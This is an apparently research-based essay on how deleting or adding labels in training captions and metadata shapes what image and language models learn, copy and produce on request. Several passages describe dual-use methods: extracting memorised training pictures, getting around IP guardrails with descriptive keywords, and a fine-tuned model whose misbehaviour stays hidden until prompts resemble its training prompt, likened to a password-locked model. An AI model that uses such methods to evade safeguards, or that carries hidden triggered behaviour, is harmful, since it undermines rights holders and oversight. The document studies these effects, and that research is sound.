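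Removing only some of the labels can still make ordinary prompting much less reliable. Zheng and colleagues trained another set of video models on captions that left out each property at random. When half of the properties were missing, the models generated letters in the requested colour 39% of the time, compared with 95% with full captions and 10% by chance. Part of the drop may come from the test prompts, which stated every property at once, while few of the training captions did.

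Wrong labels did more harm than missing ones. When the captions stated every property but half of the statements were false, the colour was right 21% of the time. With 70% false, it was right 8% of the time, which is about chance. A company that randomly replaced the illustrator's name with other artists' names would probably suppress the style more than one that deleted the name, but it would also make the other artists' labels less accurate.

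The team then tried to repair the models by training them further on up to 10,000 videos with complete captions. This restored all of the lost picture accuracy when the original captions had left out 10% of the properties, but less than a fifth of it when they had left out 30% or more.

Careless deletion could leave the illustrator's name only partly removed. When the name is in all 2,000 captions, the odds that a prompt with the name selects the style are about 100 to 1. If the company misses 200 of the captions, perhaps because they use a nickname or a misspelling that the text encoder encodes almost identically, Bayes' rule still gives odds of about 10 to 1. Two hundred is also close to the threshold for imitating modern artists. If the company misses only 20, the rule gives even odds, but a real model would probably not learn the name from so few examples.

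### An unnamed colour can stick to a named shape

When Park and colleagues raised the share of unlabelled red triangles, the triangles that the model drew in response to "blue triangle" changed from blue to purple and finally to red. The team described this drift with a simple function that training is assumed to minimise:

L = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

Here z₁ is the colour of the output, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and z₂ is its shape, with 1 for a triangle. α is the percentage of red triangles without a colour label, and s is the strength of its effect, which the team set to 0.01. The function is lowest when the shape is a triangle and the colour equals 1 − α/100. That colour is blue when no labels are missing, halfway between blue and red when half are missing, and red when all are missing. The formula reproduces the general trend under ordinary prompts, but it doesn't explain why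 some runs succeeded and others failed.

This happens because the captions determine which words a model can associate with the colour. Every triangle in the training data was red, even when all the labels were present. But with all the labels present, the captions of both red triangles and red circles included "red", so the model could attribute the colour to that word and only the shape to "triangle". When "red" was missing from the triangles' captions, "triangle" was the only remaining word that predicted the colour.

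As a result, any request for a triangle produced a red one, so red triangles didn't become harder to get. The model could no longer draw triangles in other colours. The team reported results from stronger prompts only for the models with half of the labels missing, so it's unclear whether such prompts could have separated the colour from the shape when all the labels were missing.

People often leave the same gap in the captions they write, since hardly anyone writes "red strawberry". Park and colleagues show the image generator PixArt-α returning a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry".

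Some developers use this effect deliberately. In *CLASP*, Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) teach Stable Diffusion new objects from a few example pictures each. They leave descriptive words out of the captions so that each object's whole appearance attaches to one word. If the captions for a red backpack don't mention red, the model learns the colour as part of that backpack.

An unlabelled property that varies among pictures with similar captions, like the back colour in the coloured-shapes dataset, therefore appears at some base rate, and a prompt can't select it. One that always accompanies something the captions name appears whenever a prompt uses that name. Suppose our illustrator is the only artist who draws a certain comic character, and the captions omit the illustrator's name but keep the character's. The character's name would then probably work as a label for the style in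 prompts, although using it to apply the style to a harbour could be difficult.

### From coloured shapes to full-size image generators

The simplicity of the data is a stronger reason than the small size of the models to doubt that these results apply to commercial systems. The 800-million-parameter video models also lost control over unnamed colours and sizes, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to be the main cause. In the coloured-shapes dataset, colour doesn't depend on shape, so the rest of a caption gives almost no information about a missing word. An artist's style tends to go with certain subjects, periods and materials, which captions often mention, so the small experiments probably underestimate how well a description can select an unlabelled style. Finding the wanted result by random sampling is also easier in these experiments than it would be for a style, because they have few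 alternatives and all of them are common.

A test on real pictures supports the basic mechanism. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 versions of the captions for the same images and trained ByteDance's image model BAGEL separately on each, starting from the same weights. Some versions left out whole categories of information, such as the setting or the positions of objects. Training loss was lower when the captions contained more information about the picture. Repeating the same facts in more words made almost no difference.

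Restoring the missing categories step by step also raised the models' score on GenEval2, a test of how well images match complex prompts, from 46.8 to 57.7. The test prompts became more detailed along with the training captions, so the improvement doesn't come from training alone. BAGEL had also learned from other captions before these runs began. Chen and colleagues note that content missing from a caption is still present in the pixels but doesn't train the model to produce it from text. They didn't test whether another method could get the model to produce it.

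*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper by the developers of an open image model trained on about 209 million pictures, states that if captions never describe a capability, "the model has little chance to acquire it", and that neither rewriting the prompt nor generating more samples can recover it. The developers offer this as a lesson from practice and report no experiment that tests it directly.

Removing labels does not always stop a model from producing what they described, since the video models still produced a range of colours after every mention of colour had been removed from the captions. The likelihood of producing something by chance depends on the capability. There are so many ways to get a requested sentence wrong in a picture that a model that never learned to connect prompts with lettering would have practically no chance of writing it correctly. A particular artist's style is less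 likely to appear by chance than a particular colour, but more likely than a requested sentence.

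## What language models learn when names and source tags are missing

Prose varies with its author and source, so a document usually contains many clues to a missing byline or source tag, whereas the captions in the coloured-shapes experiments contained almost no clue to a missing word.

### Why next-word prediction favours inferring the source

Suppose a training set mixes Wikipedia pages with Reddit posts, and nothing marks which is which. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use this example to write the probability of the next word as

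p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_<t, f) p(f | x_<t)

where x_t is the next word, x_<t is the text so far and f is the source. This is the hidden-factor formula with the text so far in place of the prompt. To predict well, the model needs a good estimate of p(f | x_<t), the probability of each source given the text, even though no training example states the source. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) sets out the general theory, in which a network that minimises next-word loss has to represent how likely each hidden state is, given the text so far.

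Authors write differently enough for language models to learn their individual patterns. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, each on the books of one author. They used eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and about 643,000 tokens per author (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads). The model trained on a given author made the best predictions for that author's unseen book in every case. When the team replaced all content words with a placeholder, leaving only words like "the" and "of", the models still reliably learned the author's patterns for five of the eight. Removing the content words from a text would therefore not remove all the evidence of who wrote it.

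Each of those models saw only one author, whereas a commercial model has to separate many sources by itself. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested this with an unlabeled hidden variable. One language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it in one of eight directions, chosen to be hard to notice in the text. The direction changed about every 20 tokens. A small second model then trained on the text alone. A linear readout of its internal activity identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, against 12.5% for chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the first model had produced the text. A control model trained on unsteered text beat chance but tracked the probabilities poorly. Jerpelea needed the true directions to fit the readout, so the test shows that the second model had learned the variable, but not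 whether a user could select it.

Each token in those documents supplied about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the direction, multiplying the odds of the right answer by roughly 1.05 to 1.1. Suppose a columnist wrote 1 in 100,000 of a model's training documents, and the company deleted every byline. If the columnist's style is as distinctive per token as Jerpelea's directions, the odds that a passage is by the columnist rise from 1 in 100,000 to even after about 115 to 230 tokens, or very roughly 90 to 170 words. Real clues overlap, so it would probably take more text. A byline provides the same evidence in two words, so deleting it delays the inference but doesn't prevent it.

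### Do tags weaken inference from the text?

A model that receives source tags has less need to infer the source from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) examined this effect using artificial grammars in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Each sentence grows from a single symbol through five rounds of replacement, and each round follows one of two rulebooks, which makes 32 combinations. Each tag identifies the rulebook used in one round. The team trained some models without tags. For the others, half of the training sentences had tags for the first one, three or five rounds, and the other half had blanks in place of the tags.

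The researchers then gave every model the opening of a sentence, without tags, and checked whether the completed sentence was grammatical.

| Rounds tagged in training | 5-token opening | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With five-token openings, models trained without tags usually succeeded, while those trained with full tags always failed. The team also tried to read the rulebooks from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, this worked no better than chance for models trained with three or five tags, but notably better for untagged models. Most of that gap was gone by 50 tokens. With longer openings, partly tagged models completed sentences slightly better than untagged ones, but full tagging never gave a clear advantage.

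Higuchi and colleagues explain this by dividing the model's task into two steps, inferring the tags from the text and then inferring the grammar from the text and the tags. Supplying the tags makes the grammar step easier to learn but makes the model worse at inferring tags. A long opening gives enough evidence for even a model with little skill at inferring tags to do so.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. When tested without tags, all the models had almost the same next-word loss, differing by less than 0.001 at every position measured. A model that can't infer from five tokens which rules apply should predict the next few tokens worse than one that can. A small error that ruins a whole sentence might account for part of the drop from 81% to zero. If so, the table exaggerates the difference in what the models inferred.

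If the effect is real, withholding source tags can make a model better at inferring the source from the content. Deleting the columnist's byline would remove one way to request the style, but it would also force the model to learn to recognise the columnist from a few sentences.

### Web addresses and topic tags on real text

Experiments on real web pages support only part of this. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with the domain on every page averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when the prompts contained no domain. A model trained without these added domains averaged 55.7. The first model apparently learned to depend on the tags, although a page without a domain was also an unfamiliar format for it.

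Leaving the domain off 10% of the pages was enough to prevent the loss. Saving all the untagged pages for the end of training, a method called MeCo, raised the average to 56.7. Ordinary training needed 50% more data to reach that score. So a model can learn from tags and still work without them, as long as some of its training text is untagged.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that goes against Higuchi's. The researchers trained models with several kinds of tag, then tested how well a small classifier could read a document's author, topic and quality from each model's internal activity. For all three, the classifier did worst on the model trained without tags. The author test, which used articles by 13 Guardian writers, was easy enough that the classifier identified the right writer every time in the models' later layers. The classifier used the model's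 state after up to 100 tokens. By that point the gap in the artificial grammars had mostly closed, but that doesn't explain why tags helped here. The evidence that withholding tags strengthens inference is therefore limited to short passages in an artificial language.

A tag's wording seems to matter less than which documents share it. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string and got the same average score, 56.7, which fits the earlier point that a consistent code can substitute for a name. In another experiment in *Beyond URLs*, the same five meaningless tokens appeared before most of the training text, and the model's attention to them began to vary with the quality of the document. In effect, the model had developed a rough quality label. The researchers found no such clear separation by topic.

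Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (*URLs Help, Topics Guide*, 2025) couldn't reproduce the benefit of MeCo, but full web addresses did help in their training runs. The average score rose from 46.7 to 47.8 when the test prompts included five worked examples, and only to 46.9 when they included none. That resembles Higuchi's result, in which tags helped only with longer openings. Broad topic tags didn't speed up learning in these runs, but they let users steer the output.

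Tags can also affect a model that wasn't trained with them. *MAPLE* (2026) compares language models trained with and without tags for a text's location, and tests both kinds with and without tags in the prompt. Models with tags only in training or only in the prompt predicted regional text better than models with tags in neither, and the prompt tag seemed to help more than the training tags. A prompt tag probably helps a model trained without tags because place names are common in ordinary text, so the model learns what they mean anyway. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that putting en.wikipedia.org in front of a prompt made the output less toxic even for a model trained without source tags. Deleting source tags therefore removes only some of the labels if the same names remain in running text.

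Some developers are adding tags instead. The company behind *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large released model, put the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training example. Castillo and colleagues built a model that receives descriptions of the coming text through a separate channel, which the text can't alter. It was easier to steer than comparable models, and prompts designed to counteract the steering worked less well on it. They point out that in a model without such a channel, whoever writes the preceding text controls the model's estimate of the source, and a few Reddit-like sentences may be enough to shift that estimate towards Reddit.

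### Working out a withheld name

A model can sometimes work out the missing name as well as the content behind it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) hid the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos behind codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per hidden city. The examples gave the city's distance or direction from known cities at least 2,000 km away. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, and three are normally enough to locate it. But the distances were in separate training examples, so the model had to combine them during training.

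The team trained ten models, each with different codes. Their average error on new distances was 283 km, a little more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. The models also answered questions about each hidden city's name, country and food, which no training example had included. They consistently gave the right answer for a city more often when the question contained that city's code than when it contained another city's.

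The models did worse at predicting distances to cities less than 2,000 km away, which the training examples had left out. In another task, they failed to learn some of the 19 mathematical functions they had to identify from examples of inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the researchers put up to 200 of the distance examples in a prompt instead of training on them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, but both models are now old.

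The city experiment also replaced a label rather than deleting it. "City 50337" appeared in all the examples about Paris, so questions could use it as a new name for the city. A different task came closer to deletion. Each answer in the training data came from one of two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and no word identified either function or the pair. The fine-tuned models still listed the functions more accurately than the baseline.

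Models in 2026 can identify people in a similar way without special fine-tuning. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. Given one review, without web access or a list of candidates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time. Other models ranged from 49% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 5% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

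Many of these reviewers had published other writing under their names, and the model's success at identifying a writer depended heavily on how familiar it was with them. In a test on recent fiction, Opus 5.5 named the author for 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, and for none of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unknown. The reviews also contain clues about the reviewer's expertise, so style isn't the only evidence of who wrote them.

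If a company removes a columnist's byline from 2,000 essays but keeps ten signed articles, the model may learn the name from the articles and connect it to the unsigned essays. If the company removes the name everywhere, the model can't give it. The model may still have learned the columnist's style, but Desai and colleagues asked only for names, so their test can't show whether it did.

In an informal test described in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words from an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7, and it named her. It couldn't identify a friend of hers who had published little, and instead named Piper and another member of the same chat group. The model apparently recognised a style that the friends shared and attached it to the names it knew. One reader suggested that Piper's habit of testing models on her own writing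 had made her name a likely guess. That could explain some of her results, but not the results from the thousands of conference reviews.

### Why a name can fail where a description works

A model that can name an author from a text can't necessarily produce the text from the author's name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities so that the models couldn't already know the facts. Each person appeared in the training data in only one order, either name first or description first. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the examples "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne".

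*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces part of the problem to next-word prediction, which trains a model to produce later words from earlier ones. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne therefore raises the probability of his name after a description of the composer, but does not directly train the model to produce the description after his name. Bayes' rule could convert one probability into the other, but nothing in training makes the network apply it. The model may correctly answer who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but fail to answer what Uriah Hawthorne composed.

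*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. The paper attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and most items are rare, so a rare fact may appear in only one order. Training the model on reversed text as well, while keeping names intact, greatly improved its performance on reversed questions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) is a later study of the problem.

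Where a name appears in a document therefore affects what removing it achieves. The table shows the behaviour that the reversal curse would predict for the columnist's essays, assuming the name appears nowhere else.

| Where the name appears | If the prompt gives the name | If the prompt gives a passage in the style |
|---|---|---|
| Before each essay | The model can continue in the style | The model can continue in the style, but may not name the columnist |
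| After each essay | The model may not produce the style | The model can continue in the style and name the columnist |
| Nowhere | The model can't connect the name to the style | The model can continue in the style, but can't name the columnist |

Putting a tag at the end of a document trains a model to predict the tag from the content. In *Beyond URLs*, a model trained with a two-digit quality score after each text learned to predict the score very accurately. *Beyond URLs* didn't test whether giving that model a score would make it write text of that quality.

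A developer who tests label removal only by prompting with the name could conclude that the style is gone when the model just wasn't trained to produce the style from the name. A model whose training data kept every name could fail the same test if the names came at the end of the passages. A test should also prompt with descriptions and short passages. Even then, a failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since models can store facts that ordinary questions don't bring out.

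### Labelling unwanted material instead

Some developers label material they don't want, so that the model produces it only when the label is present. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) called one version of this method "conditional training". They scored each sentence or line of the training text for qualities such as toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on whether its score passed a threshold. After training, they prompted the model with the "good" marker and, for toxicity and personal information, blocked it from producing either marker itself. According to Castillo and colleagues, the model lost little ability and produced less undesirable text, even when users wrote prompts intended to provoke it.

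The hidden-factor formula shows why this works. Suppose 1% of the training text is unwanted, and the scoring program catches 95% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. If the model reproduces the proportions in its training data, its outputs would contain the following shares of unwanted text.

| Markers in training | Output begins with | Unwanted share |
|---|---|---|
| None | No marker | 1% |
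| "Good" and "bad" | "Good" | About 0.05% |
| "Good" and "bad" | "Bad" | About 49% |

The markers make unwanted text about 20 times rarer in ordinary use, but about 49 times more common for anyone who can supply the "bad" marker. Removing labels has the opposite effects, because users can't use a label to request the material and the developer can't use one to exclude it. The material therefore stays in ordinary outputs at its base rate. Hardly anyone would notice the columnist's style at 1 in 100,000, but users would notice something common. Pony Diffusion V6's persistent pseudo-signatures may be an example.

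Unlabelled material can have a much larger effect in fine-tuning, where all the examples may share an unwanted trait. Inoculation prompting deals with this by asking for the trait during training and leaving the request out afterwards. In a harmless demonstration from *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on responses that were both playful and brief, but wanted it to learn only the playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brief responses, the model became almost as playful as one trained with neutral prompts, but showed almost none of the extra brevity.

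When a model is trained on brief responses to a neutral prompt, it can reduce its training loss by becoming briefer in general. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' experiment, leaving "red" out of the captions led the model to treat the colour as part of every triangle. If the prompt asks for a brief response, the model is already likely to give one, so training probably changes its default behaviour less. Adding such a request, known as inoculation, can also make a trait weaker than it was before training. This happened in one case where the request drew out more of the trait than the training responses contained.

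A second paper of the same name, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", tested whether the model had avoided learning the trait or had only tied it to the request. The researchers trained a model on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, and used a training prompt that described the assistant as malicious. Afterwards, the model did not misbehave on unrelated subjects under its default prompts, but prompts similar to the training prompt brought out the misbehaviour relatively easily.

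The model was thus somewhat like a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a secret string, except that the match didn't have to be exact. Prompts that mentioned writing insecure code also brought out some of the misbehaviour, as did one that told the model to write secure code.

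## Labels and the copying of training examples

Labels select from what a model has learned, and they can also change how closely it learns individual training examples. This second effect is easiest to see in exact copying of training pictures, because researchers can compare each output with the training set instead of judging its style.

### More labels, more copies

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and cars. They counted an output as a copy if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

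Models that received each picture's class copied training examples more than models that received no labels. The team first suspected the information in the classes, so they replaced the true classes with ten random ones, but copying stayed at about the same level. They then changed the number of random labels.

| Training pictures | Labels | Pictures per label | Share of outputs that were copies |
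|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | One for all pictures | 5,000 | About 10% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 random labels | About 5 | Over 90% |
| 50,000 | None | – | 0% |
| 50,000 | A unique label for each picture | 1 | Over 65% |

In a test on only part of the dataset, unique labels pushed the share above 95%.

Text captions had a similar effect when the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten classes. With 400 pictures all captioned "a picture", 22% of outputs were copies. Adding the class name to each caption raised this to 47%. With 2,000 pictures, the shares fell to 0.06% and 0.21%, so dataset size mattered even more than the captions.

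### A label as an address

The usual training loss for diffusion models has an exact best solution, and a model that reached it would only ever produce copies. At each step, its best guess at the clean picture would be

D(x_t, y) = Σ_n w_n x_n

where x_t is the noisy picture, y is the label and the sum runs over the training pictures x_n that have that label. The weights w_n add up to 1 and are larger for pictures closer to x_t. As the noise decreases, the nearest picture takes nearly all the weight, and the output ends up as that picture. Real models produce new pictures because they fall short of this solution.

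Labels make the solution easier to reach. Without them, a network has to learn how the weights in a sum over 50,000 pictures shift with every pattern of noise. With 1,000 labels on 5,000 pictures, each sum includes only about five pictures. With a unique label for each picture, the sum includes only that picture, so the network can give the same answer whatever the noise looks like. Random labels work about as well as true ones because a label only has to identify the picture, not describe it.

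Labels affect what the model learns as well as how a user retrieves it. In the experiment, over 65% of outputs were copies when the model was trained with unique labels, and none were when it was trained without labels. If labels only helped users find pictures that the model had stored anyway, training without them wouldn't have reduced this share, though users couldn't have chosen which picture to get. The unlabelled model therefore hadn't learned the pictures well enough to reproduce them in ordinary sampling. In the hidden-factor formula, with each picture as its own factor z, the labels changed p(x|z) as well as p(z|c).

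These rates don't carry over to commercial models. Gu and colleagues trained the models with unique labels on all 50,000 pictures up to 12,000 times, and a company with 200 million pictures would repeat each one far less often. The labelled models also had an extra layer of trainable numbers for the labels, which may itself have stored some of the detail from the pictures.

The address idea suggests that copying and style depend on different words in a caption. The illustrator's name appears in 2,000 captions, so the name alone narrows the sum to 2,000 pictures. A title such as "Lighthouse at Low Tide" may narrow it to one. If the company deletes the name but keeps the titles, each picture keeps its address. If it replaces the name with a different serial number in every caption, it removes the style's label but adds 2,000 addresses, as long as the text encoder can tell the numbers apart.

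### Which part of a prompt works as the key

A whole caption can be distinctive enough to identify a single picture. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. The 175 million outputs included near-copies of 109 training pictures. Most of those pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, though the team had deliberately searched among duplicated pictures. One was a portrait of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz, captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", which the model reproduced when prompted with her name alone.

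In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) tested which part of the encoded prompt has this effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP turns every prompt into 77 lists of numbers. Each word or word fragment gets one list, as does a marker at the end of the prompt, and repeats of that marker fill the unused places. CLIP's training directly optimises only the end marker's list, which has to summarise the whole prompt.

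The experiment used 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training picture. Kim and No blanked out parts of each encoded prompt and measured how similar the new image was to the original output. They counted a similarity score above 0.5 as a match.

| What they blanked out | Average similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| The end marker only | 0.95 |
| All the words | 0.42 |
| The repeats that fill the unused places | 0.07 |
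| The end marker and the repeats, leaving only the words | 0.04 |

Copying a picture therefore depended mostly on the repeated summary of the whole prompt and much less on the separate numbers for each word. Individual words still matter, because changing one before encoding also changes the summary.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 fills the unused places with a neutral symbol, and it makes far fewer exact copies. Kim and No consider the new filler the main reason. Other researchers credit the removal of duplicate pictures from the training data, and comparing the two versions can't show how much each change contributed. The encoder change that probably weakened Greg Rutkowski's name may also have reduced copying.

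Kim and No also put a neutral filler into version 1.4 at generation time, without retraining it, and the average similarity fell to 0.14. This blocked the usual way of retrieving the pictures, but they were still stored in the model because its weights hadn't changed.

### Copies from models trained without labels

Removing every label from the training data doesn't entirely prevent copying. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models without labels, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated 65,536 images from each. Among these roughly one million images, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. They identified the copies by comparing the generated images with the training set, which an outsider usually couldn't do.

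This seems to conflict with the zero that Gu and colleagues reported for their unlabelled model. One reason is probably how they counted copies. If a picture appears twice in the training set, a copy of it is equally close to its two nearest matches, so their test doesn't count it. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, which models are especially likely to copy. Nasr and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest picture with the average distance to the 50 nearest, so a single duplicate didn't stop a copy from being counted. Their models also had half as many pictures to learn, and a million outputs gave rare copies more chances to appear than the 10,000 in Gu's test.

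Nasr and colleagues also looked for weaker traces of training. A model tends to remove noise more accurately from pictures it has trained on. Using this difference, they identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of other pictures. Those models were trained with class labels, but the team got similar results with models trained without them. A model can therefore retain traces of many more pictures than it copies in full.

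### Substitute labels

Someone with access to the weights can also create labels after training. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated pictures from a model trained without labels and used a separate network to sort them into 100 groups by appearance. They discarded the groups whose pictures were least alike and trained a classifier to recognise the remaining groups in noisy pictures. They then used the classifier to steer new outputs towards a chosen group, a technique called classifier guidance. The developers of Pony Diffusion V7 also used machine-made groups as labels, but they sorted the training pictures and added the labels before training.

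The table gives results for 10,000 outputs from a CIFAR-10 model, converted from percentages to counts. It covers only the closest category of match.

| Method | Outputs that closely matched a training picture | Different training pictures matched |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 51 | 42 |
| Guidance from an ordinary classifier | 162 | 64 |
| SIDE | 261 | 76 |

SIDE produced about five times as many close matches as unguided sampling but less than twice as many different pictures, so much of the gain came from repeats of the same pictures. On ImageNet, unguided sampling gave no close matches, and SIDE's rate of 0.039% was one picture in 2,560 outputs. SIDE recovers some of what labels provide, but its effect is far smaller than that of a unique label during training.

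The *SIDE* paper also offers a theorem to explain why even random labels increase copying. According to the theorem, any label that divides the data into separate groups brings a model's outputs closer to the training pictures in the chosen group. But the theorem assumes that the model has learned each group's distribution perfectly, so it explains why outputs concentrate around a group but not why training with labels makes a model store individual pictures.

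The method in *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use groups. It guides generation towards pictures on which the model makes unusually small errors, since these are more likely to come from the training set. At first, some outputs scored well on this test without resembling real training pictures. The team reduced this problem by testing several versions of each picture, altered in colour, size and position. In experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on models trained on smaller datasets, the method extracted hundreds of training pictures within 131,072 outputs. It guides generation towards training pictures in general, so the user can't request a particular one.

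### Repeated noising and denoising

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, found copies of training pictures without using prompts, labels or an extra classifier. They added noise to a picture, let the model remove it, and repeated this 10,000 times, starting each cycle from the previous result. With little noise in each cycle, the process usually froze on a nearly blank image or, more rarely, fell into a simple repeating pattern. With more noise, the picture kept changing, but the process sometimes settled on one detailed picture for hundreds or thousands of cycles before moving on. Many of these stable pictures were copies of training pictures or of templates that recur across the web.

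In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the process settled on a room with a yellow chair, and later on one with a white sofa. Online shops use both rooms as templates and paste different artworks onto the walls. The captions describe the artwork and not the room. The model had therefore copied a room that the captions apparently didn't name, presumably because the room appeared so many times.

Stable Diffusion was trained on captions, even though the experiment used an empty prompt. The team's second model, trained on CIFAR-10 without any labels, is a better test of label removal. Its output settled on a picture of a car that Nasr and colleagues had already identified as a copied training picture, and then on the car's mirror image. The runs started from training pictures, but the same stable pictures appeared from very different starting points.

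The team didn't measure what share of all copied pictures this process finds. The process also requires control over the generation steps, which a website's operator can withhold.

Sharma and Martiniani tested whether a copied picture still depends on its prompt once the model has produced it. They used five prompts known to reproduce training pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each of five runs per prompt, they removed the prompt after the picture had appeared and ran another 1,000 cycles. The portrait of Lotz and a picture of the musician Prince each survived in four runs, a picture of Aretha Franklin survived in one, and the other two pictures survived in none. Some copies in this model thus depend on the prompt much more than others.

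### What many pictures have in common

The prompt "Abbey Road album cover" gave a different result. The model drew the zebra crossing but never settled on the actual cover, and the picture drifted away within a few cycles of removing the prompt. The test measures whether one particular picture persists, so this result is only weak evidence that a general idea depends on its label even more than a copied picture does. In another run, without any prompt, the model kept producing sofas for a long stretch without repeating any single one, and then produced a series of catalogue products.

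An artist's style is more like the sofas than the portrait of Lotz. All 2,000 of the illustrator's pictures help the model learn the style, so it doesn't need a label that singles out any one of them. Gu and colleagues' comparison of true and random classes also points to this difference. Both kinds of label led to about the same amount of copying, which depended on how finely the labels divided the pictures. But the models with true classes made better pictures, and the team suggests that this is because true classes group similar pictures together.

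Deleting labels can therefore reduce copying without removing a style. If the company deletes both names and titles and then finds no copies of the illustrator's pictures, it still doesn't know whether the model can draw a new harbour in the same style.

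## Reaching unlabelled content with other words or examples

Words that remain in the captions can replace a deleted name in a prompt. Most measurements of this use famous characters, because people agree more easily that a picture shows Mario than that it shows an illustrator's style.

### Describing a character without naming it

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 popular characters on five image models and one video model, all now old. GPT-4 wrote descriptions and keywords that left out each character's name. GPT-4V judged, with 82.5% accuracy, whether the character appeared in the output.

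The image model Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the 50 characters when given their names. It drew 24 from the 60-word descriptions that the text encoder placed closest to the names, and 16 from those it placed furthest away. The best keywords were those that appeared most often in captions with the character's name in LAION's data. Five of these worked almost as well as a 60-word description, and 20 worked better. For Mario, "videogame, plumber" was enough. Slightly misspelled names generally failed.

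Bayes' rule shows how two ordinary words can identify a character. Suppose the character appears in 1 in 50,000 pictures. If "plumber" is 25,000 times as common in captions of those pictures as elsewhere, and "videogame" is 500 times as common, the two words together raise the odds that a picture shows the character to 250 to 1 in favour. Both subjects are common separately, but hardly any other picture combines them.

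Short prompts also give better evidence of what the model learned, because a long description can supply the details itself. The prompt "videogame, plumber" doesn't mention a moustache or a red cap, so if they appear in the image, they must come from the training data.

However, these models were trained on captions that included the characters' names. "Plumber" may work because it appeared with pictures of Mario, and deleting his name would then leave its effect intact. Or it may work because the text encoder places it near "Mario", and deleting the name could then weaken its effect. He et al. didn't train a model without the names, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

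### Tests on newer models

In a larger test in March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*) gave 14 image models 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos. On average, about 50% of prompts that named the target produced recognisable protected content, compared with 27–28% of prompts that only described it. The rate was similar for 30-word descriptions, 60-word descriptions and lists of keywords.

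The 27–28% is an imperfect measure of how often prompts produced their target. The program that checked the images counted any recognisable character, celebrity or logo, so a description of one superhero that produced another was still a success. It was also right only 68% of the time on a separate set of images, and tended to flag protected content where there was none. Refused prompts counted as failures, though, so the rate understates what the models could draw.

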